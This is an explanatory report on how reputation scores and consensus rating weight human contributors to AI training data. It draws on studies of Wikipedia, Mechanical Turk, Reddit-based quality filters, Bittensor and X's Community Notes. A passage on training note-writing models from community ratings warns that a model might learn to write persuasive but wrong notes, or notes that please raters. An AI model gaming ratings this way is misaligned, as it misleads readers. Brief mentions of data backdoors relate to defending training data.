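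This approach judges people by the records of similar people instead of their own, which can be unfair in a different way. Facebook's existing contributors were somewhat more likely to be male than its average user and had 88% more friends. Some of the classifier's training labels came from the existing voting system, which counted only contributors with a record. A classifier trained this way could learn to favour newcomers who resemble existing contributors. Facebook's classifier performed worse on the random sample than on the other test data, which Eisenschlos attributes to biases in the training sets.

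### A first job and a public rating

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, explains why employers too rarely take the risk of giving a newcomer a first job. Hiring an inexperienced worker reveals how good that worker is. If this information is public, the worker benefits from it when applying for other jobs, but the first employer bears the cost of finding out. Unless workers can compensate that employer, firms will hire too few newcomers.

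Pallais tested this in an online marketplace by hiring 952 randomly selected workers and giving them either detailed or brief public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Because the selection was random, the improvement can't be due to Pallais picking the best applicants. Some workers had evidently been held back more by the lack of a record than by a lack of ability.

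An operator that trains AI models has more reason to test newcomers than a one-time employer does, because it can use what it learns about them to weight every later vote they cast. If a newcomer leaves, the operator loses the effort it spent testing them.

### Rejection and departure on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a public history of its edits, so researchers can see whose work other editors rejected and who stopped contributing. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years. Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2020), described similar patterns across the seven largest language editions, even though readership grew.

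Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined whether the newcomers had become worse or the site had become less welcoming. They sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced editors helped them judge each account's first editing session without seeing when it took place, so that they would not hold early and late arrivals to different standards. The share of newcomers acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. A drop in newcomers' quality therefore doesn't explain what happened next:

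| Newcomers acting in good faith | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted (undone) in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Over the same period, editors began to use software that let them review and reject edits much faster. Among newcomers acting in good faith, having an edit reverted in the first session reduced the odds of staying by about 39%, after adjusting for factors such as the number of edits and the year. If the revert was made with an algorithmic tool, the remaining odds fell by another 88%, but this estimate is very uncertain and only just statistically significant. In a larger sample that included vandals, the further reduction was 49%.

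The tools may have discouraged newcomers partly by making it easy to reject an edit without discussing it. When newcomers asked about a revert on an article's discussion page, editors who had used Huggle, a program for reviewing edits quickly, replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% for editors who had reverted by hand in 2010.

Even so, at least 79% of the good-faith newcomers who stopped editing in early 2007 had not had an edit reverted in their first session, since 88.3% stopped and only 18.2% had been reverted. The rise in reverts also explains only a small part of the fall in retention. It affected an additional 12.1% of newcomers, about a quarter of whom would have stayed at the 2006 rate. If reverts had driven away that entire quarter, retention would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, but it dropped by 13.9.

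This arithmetic leaves out reverts in later sessions and deleted articles, which Halfaker and colleagues counted separately. The samples are also small, with around 80 good-faith newcomers in each half-year, so the two retention rates represent roughly 20 and 9 people. The study is observational, and some newcomers whose edits were reverted may have been less committed from the start.

For a training system, a count of rejected contributions understates the loss because it omits what people would have contributed if they had stayed. Many would have left under any rule, since even in early 2006 about three quarters of Wikipedia's well-meaning newcomers left within months. A probation period of 200 answers therefore excludes many people permanently, even if the operator intends it to be temporary, because they leave before completing it.

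### Flagging the edit instead of the editor

Human reviewers also use reputation informally, by checking edits more closely when the editor has no account or profile page. Software that scores the edit itself might make them rely less on such clues. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, tested this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where a program estimated the probability that each edit was damaging and flagged edits that scored above certain thresholds.

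The thresholds were arbitrary, so edits scoring just below and just above a threshold should be nearly identical except for the flag. Any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is then an effect of the flag. The table shows how often reviewers reverted edits at the "maybe damaging" threshold, the lowest the team studied.

| Editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
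| Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Account without a profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, reviewers rejected edits from people without accounts about three times as often as edits with similar scores from account holders. The flag reduced the gap from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points by increasing rejections in both groups, with a larger increase for account holders.

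The flag reduced one disadvantage of having no reputation but increased another among account holders. The gap between those without a profile page and those with one grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Most committed editors create a profile page early on, so a missing page is a sign of a newcomer.

More rejections may still be fair if the additional ones were correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked for mistakes by measuring how often a third editor reversed the reviewer's decision. At the next threshold, "likely damaging", the share of reverts that were reversed fell slightly for people without accounts, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and didn't change detectably for account holders without a profile page. On this evidence, the flags did not lead reviewers to make more mistakes. However, this measure misses mistakes that no third editor noticed, and the study did not measure whether the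 affected editors stayed.

These results complicate the case against Wikipedia's tools. Software can flag bad edits by established editors that reviewers would otherwise let pass, but reviewers may still treat a flagged newcomer more harshly than an established editor with the same score.

### Entry thresholds on labour platforms

Paid platforms may turn newcomers away before they submit anything. Amazon's Mechanical Turk let clients restrict a task to workers with a minimum number of completed tasks or a minimum approval rate, the share of past work that clients had accepted. Academic researchers commonly required 100 completed tasks and 95% approval.

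According to *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019), about 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks. The rule requiring 100 completed tasks excluded these workers however good they were, and they could reach 100 only by working for clients who did not apply it. The most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of all tasks. The rule was probably only one reason for this concentration, since experienced workers may also spend more time on the site and use software to find desirable tasks first.

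Robinson and colleagues then recruited workers with fewer than 50 completed tasks and compared them with workers who met the usual requirements. They report that researchers could include the inexperienced workers without lowering data quality. The team had ties to TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on the marketplace, and used its records.

Newer evidence suggests that the approval rate had stopped filtering out careless workers. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested 1,331 workers in 2024. They asked survey questions in two wordings to see whether each worker answered consistently, and mixed in checks such as "Calculate 17 − 12". Workers with at least 95% approval and workers recruited with no requirement both missed many of the checks and gave inconsistent answers. In a pilot, the strictest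 set of checks excluded about 80% to 85% of each group.

The likely reason is that nearly everyone passed the threshold. Shimoni and Axelrod cite earlier findings that almost all workers recruited without restrictions already had an approval rate of 95% or more. A score that clients rarely lower is a weak measure of quality. Requiring 100 completed tasks does exclude people, but it selects for experience regardless of how good the work was.

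Shimoni and Axelrod got much better results from "Masters", whom Amazon selected by monitoring their performance across many tasks, and who almost never missed a check. Strict selection can therefore work when it relies on informative evidence, but newcomers can't qualify if they must first show a long record of good work. Strict selection also changes who supplies the data. The Masters' average age was 45 in the main experiment, compared with 33 and 34 in the other two groups. This age difference matters little for sums, but could matter for preference data if older and younger people like different answers.

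Both studies used surveys and short psychological tests, so they are only indirect evidence about AI training labels. The 2024 study didn't separate new workers from experienced ones within the groups that did badly, so its results don't show that newcomers were responsible.

A record's value also depends on the platform that keeps it. Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, and its workers will start as newcomers on their next platform unless it accepts their old record. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers were using AI to complete tasks, so a good record did not always show that a person had done the work.

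### The case for probation

Operators have good reason to be wary of newcomers, because new and anonymous contributors cause more trouble. In the Wikipedia flagging study, people without accounts made 94% of the edits that scored close to the "very likely damaging" threshold, while account holders with a profile page made about 0.2%. The software was biased against people without accounts, but reviewers reverted 85% of the edits in this range. A low starting weight also discourages people from abandoning a bad record, as Friedman and Resnick's model shows.

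Many newcomers mean well, even if their rate of abuse is higher. About 20% of new Wikipedia editors acted in bad faith from 2006 onwards, so excluding all newcomers would have shut out about four well-meaning people for every one acting in bad faith. Some of the well-meaning people would have contributed nothing useful, because the researchers counted those who tried to help and failed as acting in good faith.

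The break-even rule from the ten-vote example applies here. If 20% of newcomers' contributions are bad, excluding all newcomers is worthwhile only when a bad contribution does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. At Facebook's 43% rate of wrong claims, the threshold drops to 1.3 times. On Wikipedia the harm may be small, since an editor can undo vandalism with a click. A backdoor in a trained model could do far more harm because nobody may notice it until someone uses it.

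The loss from excluding newcomers also depends on whether anyone else can supply what they would have contributed. Suppose everyone is right 80% of the time, errors are independent and votes count equally. If five established contributors answer each question, their majority is right 94.2% of the time, and adding two newcomers raises this to 96.7%. If only one established contributor answers, adding two newcomers raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, a gain almost four times as large. If only a newcomer knows a café's phone number, excluding that newcomer leaves the entry blank.

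## Do established contributors gain lasting control over what a model learns?

Established contributors can keep a high weight long after their work gets worse. Their influence can also outlast their contributions if an operator judges everyone else's texts against the ones they wrote or voted for. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but there is no direct evidence that entrenchment has made a trained model worse.

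### A test for entrenchment

A contributor whose high weight reflects good current work is not entrenched. An operator can test for this by checking whether the contributor's reputation score still predicts the quality of their new contributions, and whether a newcomer doing equal work would reach equal weight.

Suppose Vera got 900 of her first 1,000 checked answers right but now gets only 60% right. Theo has just joined and also gets 60% right. The operator uses the Beta(1, 1) score and the log-odds weight, so at 60% accuracy, both should have a weight of 0.41.

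| Further checked answers from each | Vera's weight | Theo's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

After 100 answers of the same quality, Vera still has almost five times Theo's weight. The score fails both checks because the formula counts a right answer from years ago as much as one from today. Vera would have to give about 2,000 answers at her new standard before her estimated accuracy fell even to 70%.

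If both of them were right 90% of the time, the same formula would do well, since Theo would nearly catch up after 100 checked answers. A score can also pass one check and fail the other. In a vouching system, for example, the most trusted people may all do excellent work while an equally good stranger keeps a score at or near zero.

The operator has to measure quality without using the reputation weights it is testing. If quality means agreement with the weighted vote, established contributors will look accurate whenever they outvote everyone else. Giving all contributors the same gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, avoids most of this problem.

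### How an early lead grows

On a site with public votes, contributions that more people see collect more votes. Those votes raise the contributor's score, and the site may then show that person's work more prominently. If the operator uses the score as a training weight, that person's work also has more influence on the model. Under consensus-based scoring, the weight also helps decide which answer counts as correct, so early leaders partly set the standard for scoring later contributors. This gives later contributors a reason to conform. The cold-start loop also keeps newcomers' records short.

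Programmers on GitHub can star a repository, which holds a project's code, to bookmark it or show approval. In *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% of the developers surveyed said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. A project with many stars therefore attracts more people who might add another.

Voting records alone can't show how much of a high score comes from such a loop, because good work attracts votes too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two effects with an experiment on a social news site. They gave randomly chosen comments a false up-vote or down-vote at the start, so the comments they boosted were on average no better than the others.

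A false up-vote on a comment made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. False down-votes had no clear overall effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people added their own negative votes while others corrected the false one, and the two reactions cancelled out. There was little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

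The experiment followed individual comments on one site and did not track anyone's reputation over years. A 25% advantage is also modest if weights rise in proportion to scores. It can be decisive, however, if comments need a minimum score to be included. If the minimum is 10, a comment that a lucky first vote lifts from 8 to 10 is included, while an equally good comment without that vote is left out.

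### Early leaders in 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, studied much longer-lasting influence. They tested the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's theory that as an organisation grows, a small group of early members takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. They used the complete edit records, from 2004 to April 2010, of 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia.

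As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, who have formal authority over other users. Each one-log-unit increase in registered contributors multiplied the odds of a new appointment by 0.81. If Shaw and Hill used natural logarithms, the odds were about 38% lower for a wiki with ten times as many contributors. Existing administrators also did more of the administrative work as their wikis grew.

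A 1% increase in accounts was also associated with a 5% increase in the number of experienced editors' contributions that administrators reverted, with the amount of work by experienced editors held constant. This estimate can only apply to small changes, since it would imply about thirty times as many reverts if the number of accounts doubled. Still, it suggests that a long record gave editors little protection unless they were administrators themselves.

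Shaw and Hill show that early leaders kept their positions, but they did not measure whether the leaders' judgement had declined. Some of the reverts may have been justified, and some of the wikis looked more democratic than others.

Who runs a wiki matters for AI training because developers train models on wikis, above all Wikipedia, as examples of good writing. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian editions of Wikipedia, calls self-governing communities inherently vulnerable to capture, in which a minority takes over a community's rules to serve its own personal, ideological or financial interests.

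### Reddit votes and GPT-3's quality filter

In 2019, OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. If karma here meant the post's displayed score, which starts at 1, a page needed only two net upvotes from other users to qualify.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines OpenWebText, a public replica of OpenAI's unreleased WebText dataset. In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with about 1.5% of the documents each. Large news sites publish a great deal, so this concentration does not prove entrenchment.

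For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish three collections it considered good (WebText, Wikipedia and a set of books) from random web pages, then used it to filter the wider web. A page that nobody had posted on Reddit was therefore more likely to be included if it resembled pages that Reddit users had voted for.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter estimates the probability that a text is high quality. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from more urban, better-educated areas with more expensive homes. Each factor had a small effect. For instance, doubling local home values added one percentage point to a school's average score.

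Small effects add up when they occur together, as the study's estimates show for two imaginary public schools:

| | City school | Rural school |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the county that is rural | 0% | 100% |
| Adults with a degree | 60% | 15% |
| Typical home value | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Pupils | 2,000 | 250 |

The city school's articles would score about 14 percentage points higher (calculated). But the factors in the study explained only 14% of the differences between real schools.

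Nobody graded the articles, so the wealthier schools may have published better ones. However, other checks suggest the filter measured quality poorly. It gave similar scores to news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy. The topic of an English exam essay predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

The study can't show how much of the filter's preference came from Reddit votes, because the replica of WebText made up only a third of the filter's examples of good text. Gururangan and colleagues also tested the filter without training a model on the text it selected, and they left the filter's effect on models' behaviour to future research.

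### Training only on popular code

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained several versions of a code-writing model with 1.1 billion parameters, each on a differently filtered set of Python, Java and JavaScript files. They trained one version only on repositories with at least five GitHub stars, following earlier developers who had used stars as a sign of quality. This filter cut the data from 268 to 83 gigabytes.

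It also made the model worse. When the model had to write functions from descriptions, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. It was also worse at filling in a missing line of code:

| Language | Correct lines, all files | Correct lines, starred repositories only |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 61% | 57% |
| Python | 42% | 37% |

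Part of the drop may come from the smaller dataset. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the one restricted to starred repositories repeated its files about three times as often. But Ben Allal and colleagues note that it fell behind early in training and conclude that the quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. Removing more near-duplicates slightly improved the model's ability to write functions, so filtering in itself was not the problem.

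Stars measure a project's popularity, so this experiment shows that filtering by popularity can exclude useful material. More than 40% of the files came from projects with no stars. The experiment does not show that the popular projects were entrenched, because nobody checked whether their code had become worse since they earned their stars. It also did not test whether the filter would have kept saboteurs out, which would depend partly on how easily they could buy stars.

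### Correcting for early comments

Earlier Reddit comments tend to get more votes because more people see them. Researchers at Stanford tried to remove this advantage from their Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and the law. The dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and it labels that comment as the preferred one. Developers can use the dataset to train a reward model, which learns to score a language model's answers.

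Suppose a comment posted at 9:00 has 40 points. If another posted at 11:00 reaches 60, it has scored higher despite less exposure, so the pair goes into the dataset. If it reaches only 30, the pair is left out, because the earlier comment may be better or may just have been visible for longer. One line of the dataset's documentation reverses this rule, but the introduction and data fields match the version given here.

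The rule discards a lot of information, because an earlier comment can never count as better than a later one, however good it is. It also leaves other advantages in place. The documentation acknowledges that voters could see existing scores and that a high score attracts more votes, citing Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. A well-known commenter can also post late and win on reputation, because the rule corrects for a comment's age but not for its author's standing.

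### What current filters use

Reddit votes still influence some filters built after WebText and GPT-3. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a classifier usually called the DCLM filter. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its examples of good text come from the highest-karma answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a filter that uses both sources and adds two collections of chatbot conversations.

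The DCLM filter can reward forum habits that have nothing to do with accuracy. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most raise a page's score under the filter, including "ELI5", short for the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and "Edit:", which Reddit users type when they add to a post. News articles may now be at a disadvantage, because the filter's examples of good text contain very few of them, as *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes. GPT-3's filter favoured news-like writing, so the preferred style changed within about four years. Contributors whose writing serves as the examples keep their influence only until developers choose new ones.

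Developers already have alternatives to karma. Some ask a language model to rate each page, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Another method, BETR, favours pages that resemble benchmark questions. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared both with the filter based on OpenHermes and Reddit answers. The average benchmark score was 51.4% with that filter, 51.3% with ratings by a Llama model, and 53.8% with BETR. Developers could apparently stop using karma without losing accuracy on these tests, although BETR's lead is less impressive because it selects text to match benchmarks. Dropping votes would not make a filter neutral, since *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that filters for harmful language disproportionately flag mentions of women and transgender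 people.

People whose writing serves as a quality filter's examples of good text may also have less control than the filter's design suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that these filters help by removing poor pages, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the examples. In that case, the examples mainly affect which pages are excluded from training.

### Weight by stake in Bittensor

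Some networks weight participants by their *stake*, the amount of a digital currency they have locked up. People can buy stake, unlike a reputation score. But participants also earn currency as a reward, so those who did well in the past can use their earnings to gain more influence.

Bittensor is a large network of this kind. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as language modelling and image generation, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each subnet has up to 256 participants, divided into "miners", who do the AI work, and "validators", who score it. Miners together receive 41% of the subnet's new currency, validators together receive another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

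The network combines validators' scores by taking a stake-weighted median, the score with half of the stake on either side, and cutting back scores that are too far from it. Suppose four validators, each with 10% of the stake, give a miner 0.9, and a fifth, with 60%, gives it 0.2. The median is 0.2, so the fifth validator has set the result alone. Validators earn less if they stray from the consensus, so the four lose income even if they are right, while the fifth earns more currency to stake.

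Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets (accounts) in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. That figure includes miners, whose stake does not influence scoring; among validators alone, the top 1% held 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority.

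Miners' stake had almost no correlation with their performance, yet their rewards correlated much more strongly with stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with performance (0.10 to 0.30). Stake therefore fails the first check for entrenchment, at least for miners. Validators' stake did correlate with their performance (0.45 to 0.65), but this is weak evidence of good judgement because Lui and Sun measured validators' performance by their agreement with the consensus, which large holders can pull towards their own scores.

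Older subnets, however, were less concentrated than new ones. Concentration levelled off after about six months, at roughly what it would be with twelve equal holders. New participants may have diluted the early holders' share, or the subnets that survived may have been less concentrated from the start.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a company in the same field, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in other online organisations that encode their voting rules in software. Designers had introduced staking and vote delegation to improve security or participation, but both helped to concentrate voting power.

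Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's main developers, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on computers whose owners needed no prior approval to take part. In April 2026 Covenant left Bittensor, accusing one of its co-founders of having far more control than the network's public image suggested. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. Neither this dispute nor the figures on stake show whether concentrated control made any model worse.

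### The missing comparison

A study could directly measure the harm done by outdated reputations by training the same model twice on the same contributions. One run would weight contributors by their whole record and the other by their recent checked work, with the same total weight in each. If the second model did better, the difference would be the harm. None of these studies made that comparison. SantaCoder came closest, but its filter changed the amount of data and selected for popularity, which may or may not have been out of date.

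Many public datasets, such as HelpSteer2, can't be used for such a test because they don't record who contributed what and when. A company that runs its own labelling platform should have these records.

Established contributors' influence could help or harm the model. If most of them still do good work, their long records give steadier estimates and do little harm. Even those whose work has declined do limited damage unless they share an outdated belief. With the weights from the earlier example, after 100 further answers each, it would take fifteen newcomers like Theo to outvote three people like Vera.

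## Can a scoring system tell a dissenter from a saboteur?

A system that scores people only on agreement can't distinguish an honest dissenter from a saboteur, because both lose points for disagreeing. Systems that score how consistent a person's judgements are treat some dissenters more fairly, but a consistent saboteur can also score well. Much of the evidence comes from Community Notes, where X added consensus-based scoring in 2022. X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can examine what changed.

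### Why fact-checking votes matter for AI training

Volunteers on X's Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. AI systems now write some of the notes. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. These notes made up 7.4% of all notes over the period and 12.7% in March. Based on human ratings, X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

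The same ratings could also train the models. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a draft note. The developer would combine these predictions to estimate the helpfulness score the note would receive on Community Notes, then train the writing model to raise that estimate.

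Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that such a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. If raters vote for the result they expect, the model would also learn to write what people think others will approve. According to Purnell, X has not documented which models power the AI accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models have already learned from the ratings.

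### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + hᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × gₙ

Here μ is the overall average, hᵤ is how lenient rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is. The last term, the product of fᵤ and gₙ, measures how well the rater's and note's viewpoints match. The algorithm places raters (fᵤ) and notes (gₙ) on a single scale from one political side to the other, so the product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm chooses the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. X shows a note to the public if iₙ is at least 0.4 and labels it "Not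 Helpful" if iₙ is below −0.05.

Suppose the overall average is 0.4, everyone is equally lenient, and there are 80 raters at +0.5 on the viewpoint scale and 20 at −0.5. Leaving out the penalty, two notes with the same approval rate can get very different scores:

| | Raters at +0.5 who chose "Helpful" | Raters at −0.5 who chose "Helpful" | Approval | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.1 |
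| Note with broad support | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.4 |

For the partisan note, the viewpoint match adds 0.5 on one side and subtracts 0.5 on the other. A helpfulness of 0.1 fits every rating exactly, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. X would show only the note with broad support. At this stage the algorithm protects minorities well, because 20 people can block a note that 80 people like.

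### The penalty for disagreeing

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced *Rating Impact*, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when the two conflict. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can lose that right if at least three of their five latest notes end up with the status "Not Helpful".

A related score determines whether a contributor's ratings count in full. An undated guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, defines it as the share of a person's ratings that matched the final status, with an extra penalty for endorsing abusive notes. Ratings from contributors who score below 0.66 don't count in a second round of scoring. Only ratings made before a note receives its status affect the score, so contributors can't raise their score by copying a published result, though they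 can still raise it by guessing the result in advance.

Suppose Maya, a doctor, rates 20 notes and honestly disagrees with the final status of eight. Boris also rates 20 notes and votes against eight accurate ones to protect a company. Each matches the final status of 12 notes, so each scores 0.60 and is excluded from the second round. If Maya had voted for the result she expected on two of the eight notes she disagreed with, she would have scored 0.70 and kept her influence.

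Two features of the system soften the penalty. A note gets "Helpful" status only with support from both sides, so a rater who opposes it is more likely to have judged poorly than one who opposes a simple majority. Raters also face no penalty for disagreeing about notes that never receive a final status. Most notes never do, and Purnell's figures imply that only about 13% of human-written notes had received one.

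### What changed after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that raters had started to conform. They ran X's published code week by week on the public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to estimate each rater's position on the viewpoint scale. They treated 1 October 2022 as the date the new rule took effect, and called the less populated side of the scale the minority.

| | Before | After |
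|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, for 1,202 continuing users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Whether a rater and a note were on the same side was a strong predictor of the rating before October, but a much weaker one afterwards, even among people who had been active throughout. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as minority raters moving towards the result they expected.

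The share of posts whose first note ended up as "Helpful" also rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than on others (from 6.2% to 19.9%). In a closer comparison of the weeks around the change, the gap between the two groups grew by 8.8 percentage points in the first 12 weeks and by 11.9 points in the 14 weeks after that.

Minority raters seem to have stayed on the site but moved from controversial topics to ones where agreement was easier. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, while the total number of notes they rated did not fall.

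The topic sorting was rough. It counted the rivalry between fans of the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic, and when it and an AI classifier both assigned one, they agreed only about 11% of the time. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that classifier alone. Two AI classifiers gave broadly the same pattern, and so did a measure that ignored topics and counted the 20% of notes with the most extreme viewpoint scores as controversial.

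### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The study shows that rating behaviour changed around October 2022 by more than chance would explain, but it can't isolate Rating Impact as the cause because too much else happened at the same time. In an announcement dated 6 October, which Purnell cites, Twitter made helpful notes visible to all US users. Elon Musk bought the company three weeks later, and the US midterm elections followed in November. The company also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around then, which probably explains why the share of helpful notes rose on both kinds of topic. Any of these events could have changed who rated notes, which notes they saw and how seriously they took the task.

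Alimohammadi and colleagues address part of this by comparing early users, active before October, with people who joined between October and January. Over those months, early users moved 0.049 towards the majority on the viewpoint scale, and new users hardly moved. A general drift of the scale should have affected both groups. But the new users were also subject to Rating Impact, so they are not a proper control group, and they may have conformed from their first day.

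The size of the effect also depends on the software. The minority share among early users fell by 6.6 percentage points between the two periods with X's code from 2022, and by 3.0 points with part of the 2025 code.

A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could even be an improvement, since the correlation would also fall if raters stopped voting for their own side and began to judge notes on their merits. The rise in prediction error doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who all follow an expected result should be easier to predict, unless they guess it badly. X could find out by exempting a random half of its raters from the score and comparing the two halves over the same weeks.

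### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also describe mathematically what happens if people do conform. In their model, a rater balances an honest view against the cost of contradicting the expected result, and the best compromise is

reported rating = ρ × honest view + (1 − ρ) × expected result

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower on more controversial notes. Suppose Maya privately thinks a note deserves 0.1 but expects it to end up with a 1. If the note is uncontroversial and ρ is 0.9, she reports 0.19, which rounds to "Not Helpful". If it is controversial and ρ is 0.2, she reports 0.82, which rounds to "Helpful". The system then records her as a supporter of a note she considers bad.

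If everyone reports honestly, the estimated helpfulness of each note approaches its true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, the estimate for at least one note approaches a wrong value, so more ratings will not correct it. Raters who are only slightly on the minority side can also appear to be on the majority side, which makes the minority look smaller than it is.

These results explain why conformity would matter, but they are not further evidence that it occurred, because conformity is one of the model's assumptions. Another is that each note has a true level of helpfulness for the algorithm to find.

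### Scoring steadiness instead of agreement

As an alternative to Rating Impact, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are once the algorithm has allowed for their viewpoint and leniency. It works in three steps:

1. Run the usual algorithm and calculate each *residual*, the difference between a person's actual rating and the predicted one.
2. Calculate the variance of each person's residuals, which is small if the predictions are always close.
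3. Run the algorithm again, giving each person a weight of 1 divided by that variance.

If a rater's residuals are typically 0.1 in either direction, the variance is 0.01 and the weight is 100. Residuals of 0.4 give a variance of 0.16 and a weight of about 6. A minority rater who predictably disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight, because the viewpoint match already accounts for the disagreement, so the residuals stay small.

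Alimohammadi and colleagues tested this on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, predicting each week's ratings from the data up to the week before. The average size of the error fell by 5.7% and the median by 28.0%. The smaller drop in the average suggests that the largest errors remained. The test measures how well the method predicts people's ratings of a note, not whether the note is accurate. It also used ratings made under the existing rules, so it can't show whether people would rate more honestly under the new method, a question the team leaves open.

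A steady saboteur could also score well. In the following calculation, the helpfulness of notes has a variance of 0.04, and an ordinary honest rater's random errors have a variance of 0.09.

| Rater | Behaviour | Residual variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Judges quality and viewpoint, with random errors | 0.09 | 11 |
| Partisan | Rates purely by side and ignores quality | 0.04 | 25 |
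| Reverser | Marks good notes down and bad notes up | 0.16 | 6 |
| Statistician | Rates like the ordinary rater, but takes off 0.8 for faulty statistics in one note out of five | 0.19 | 5 |

The partisan gets more than twice the ordinary rater's weight while providing no information about quality. The partisan's residuals come only from ignoring how helpful each note is, and notes differ in helpfulness by less than an ordinary rater's random error.

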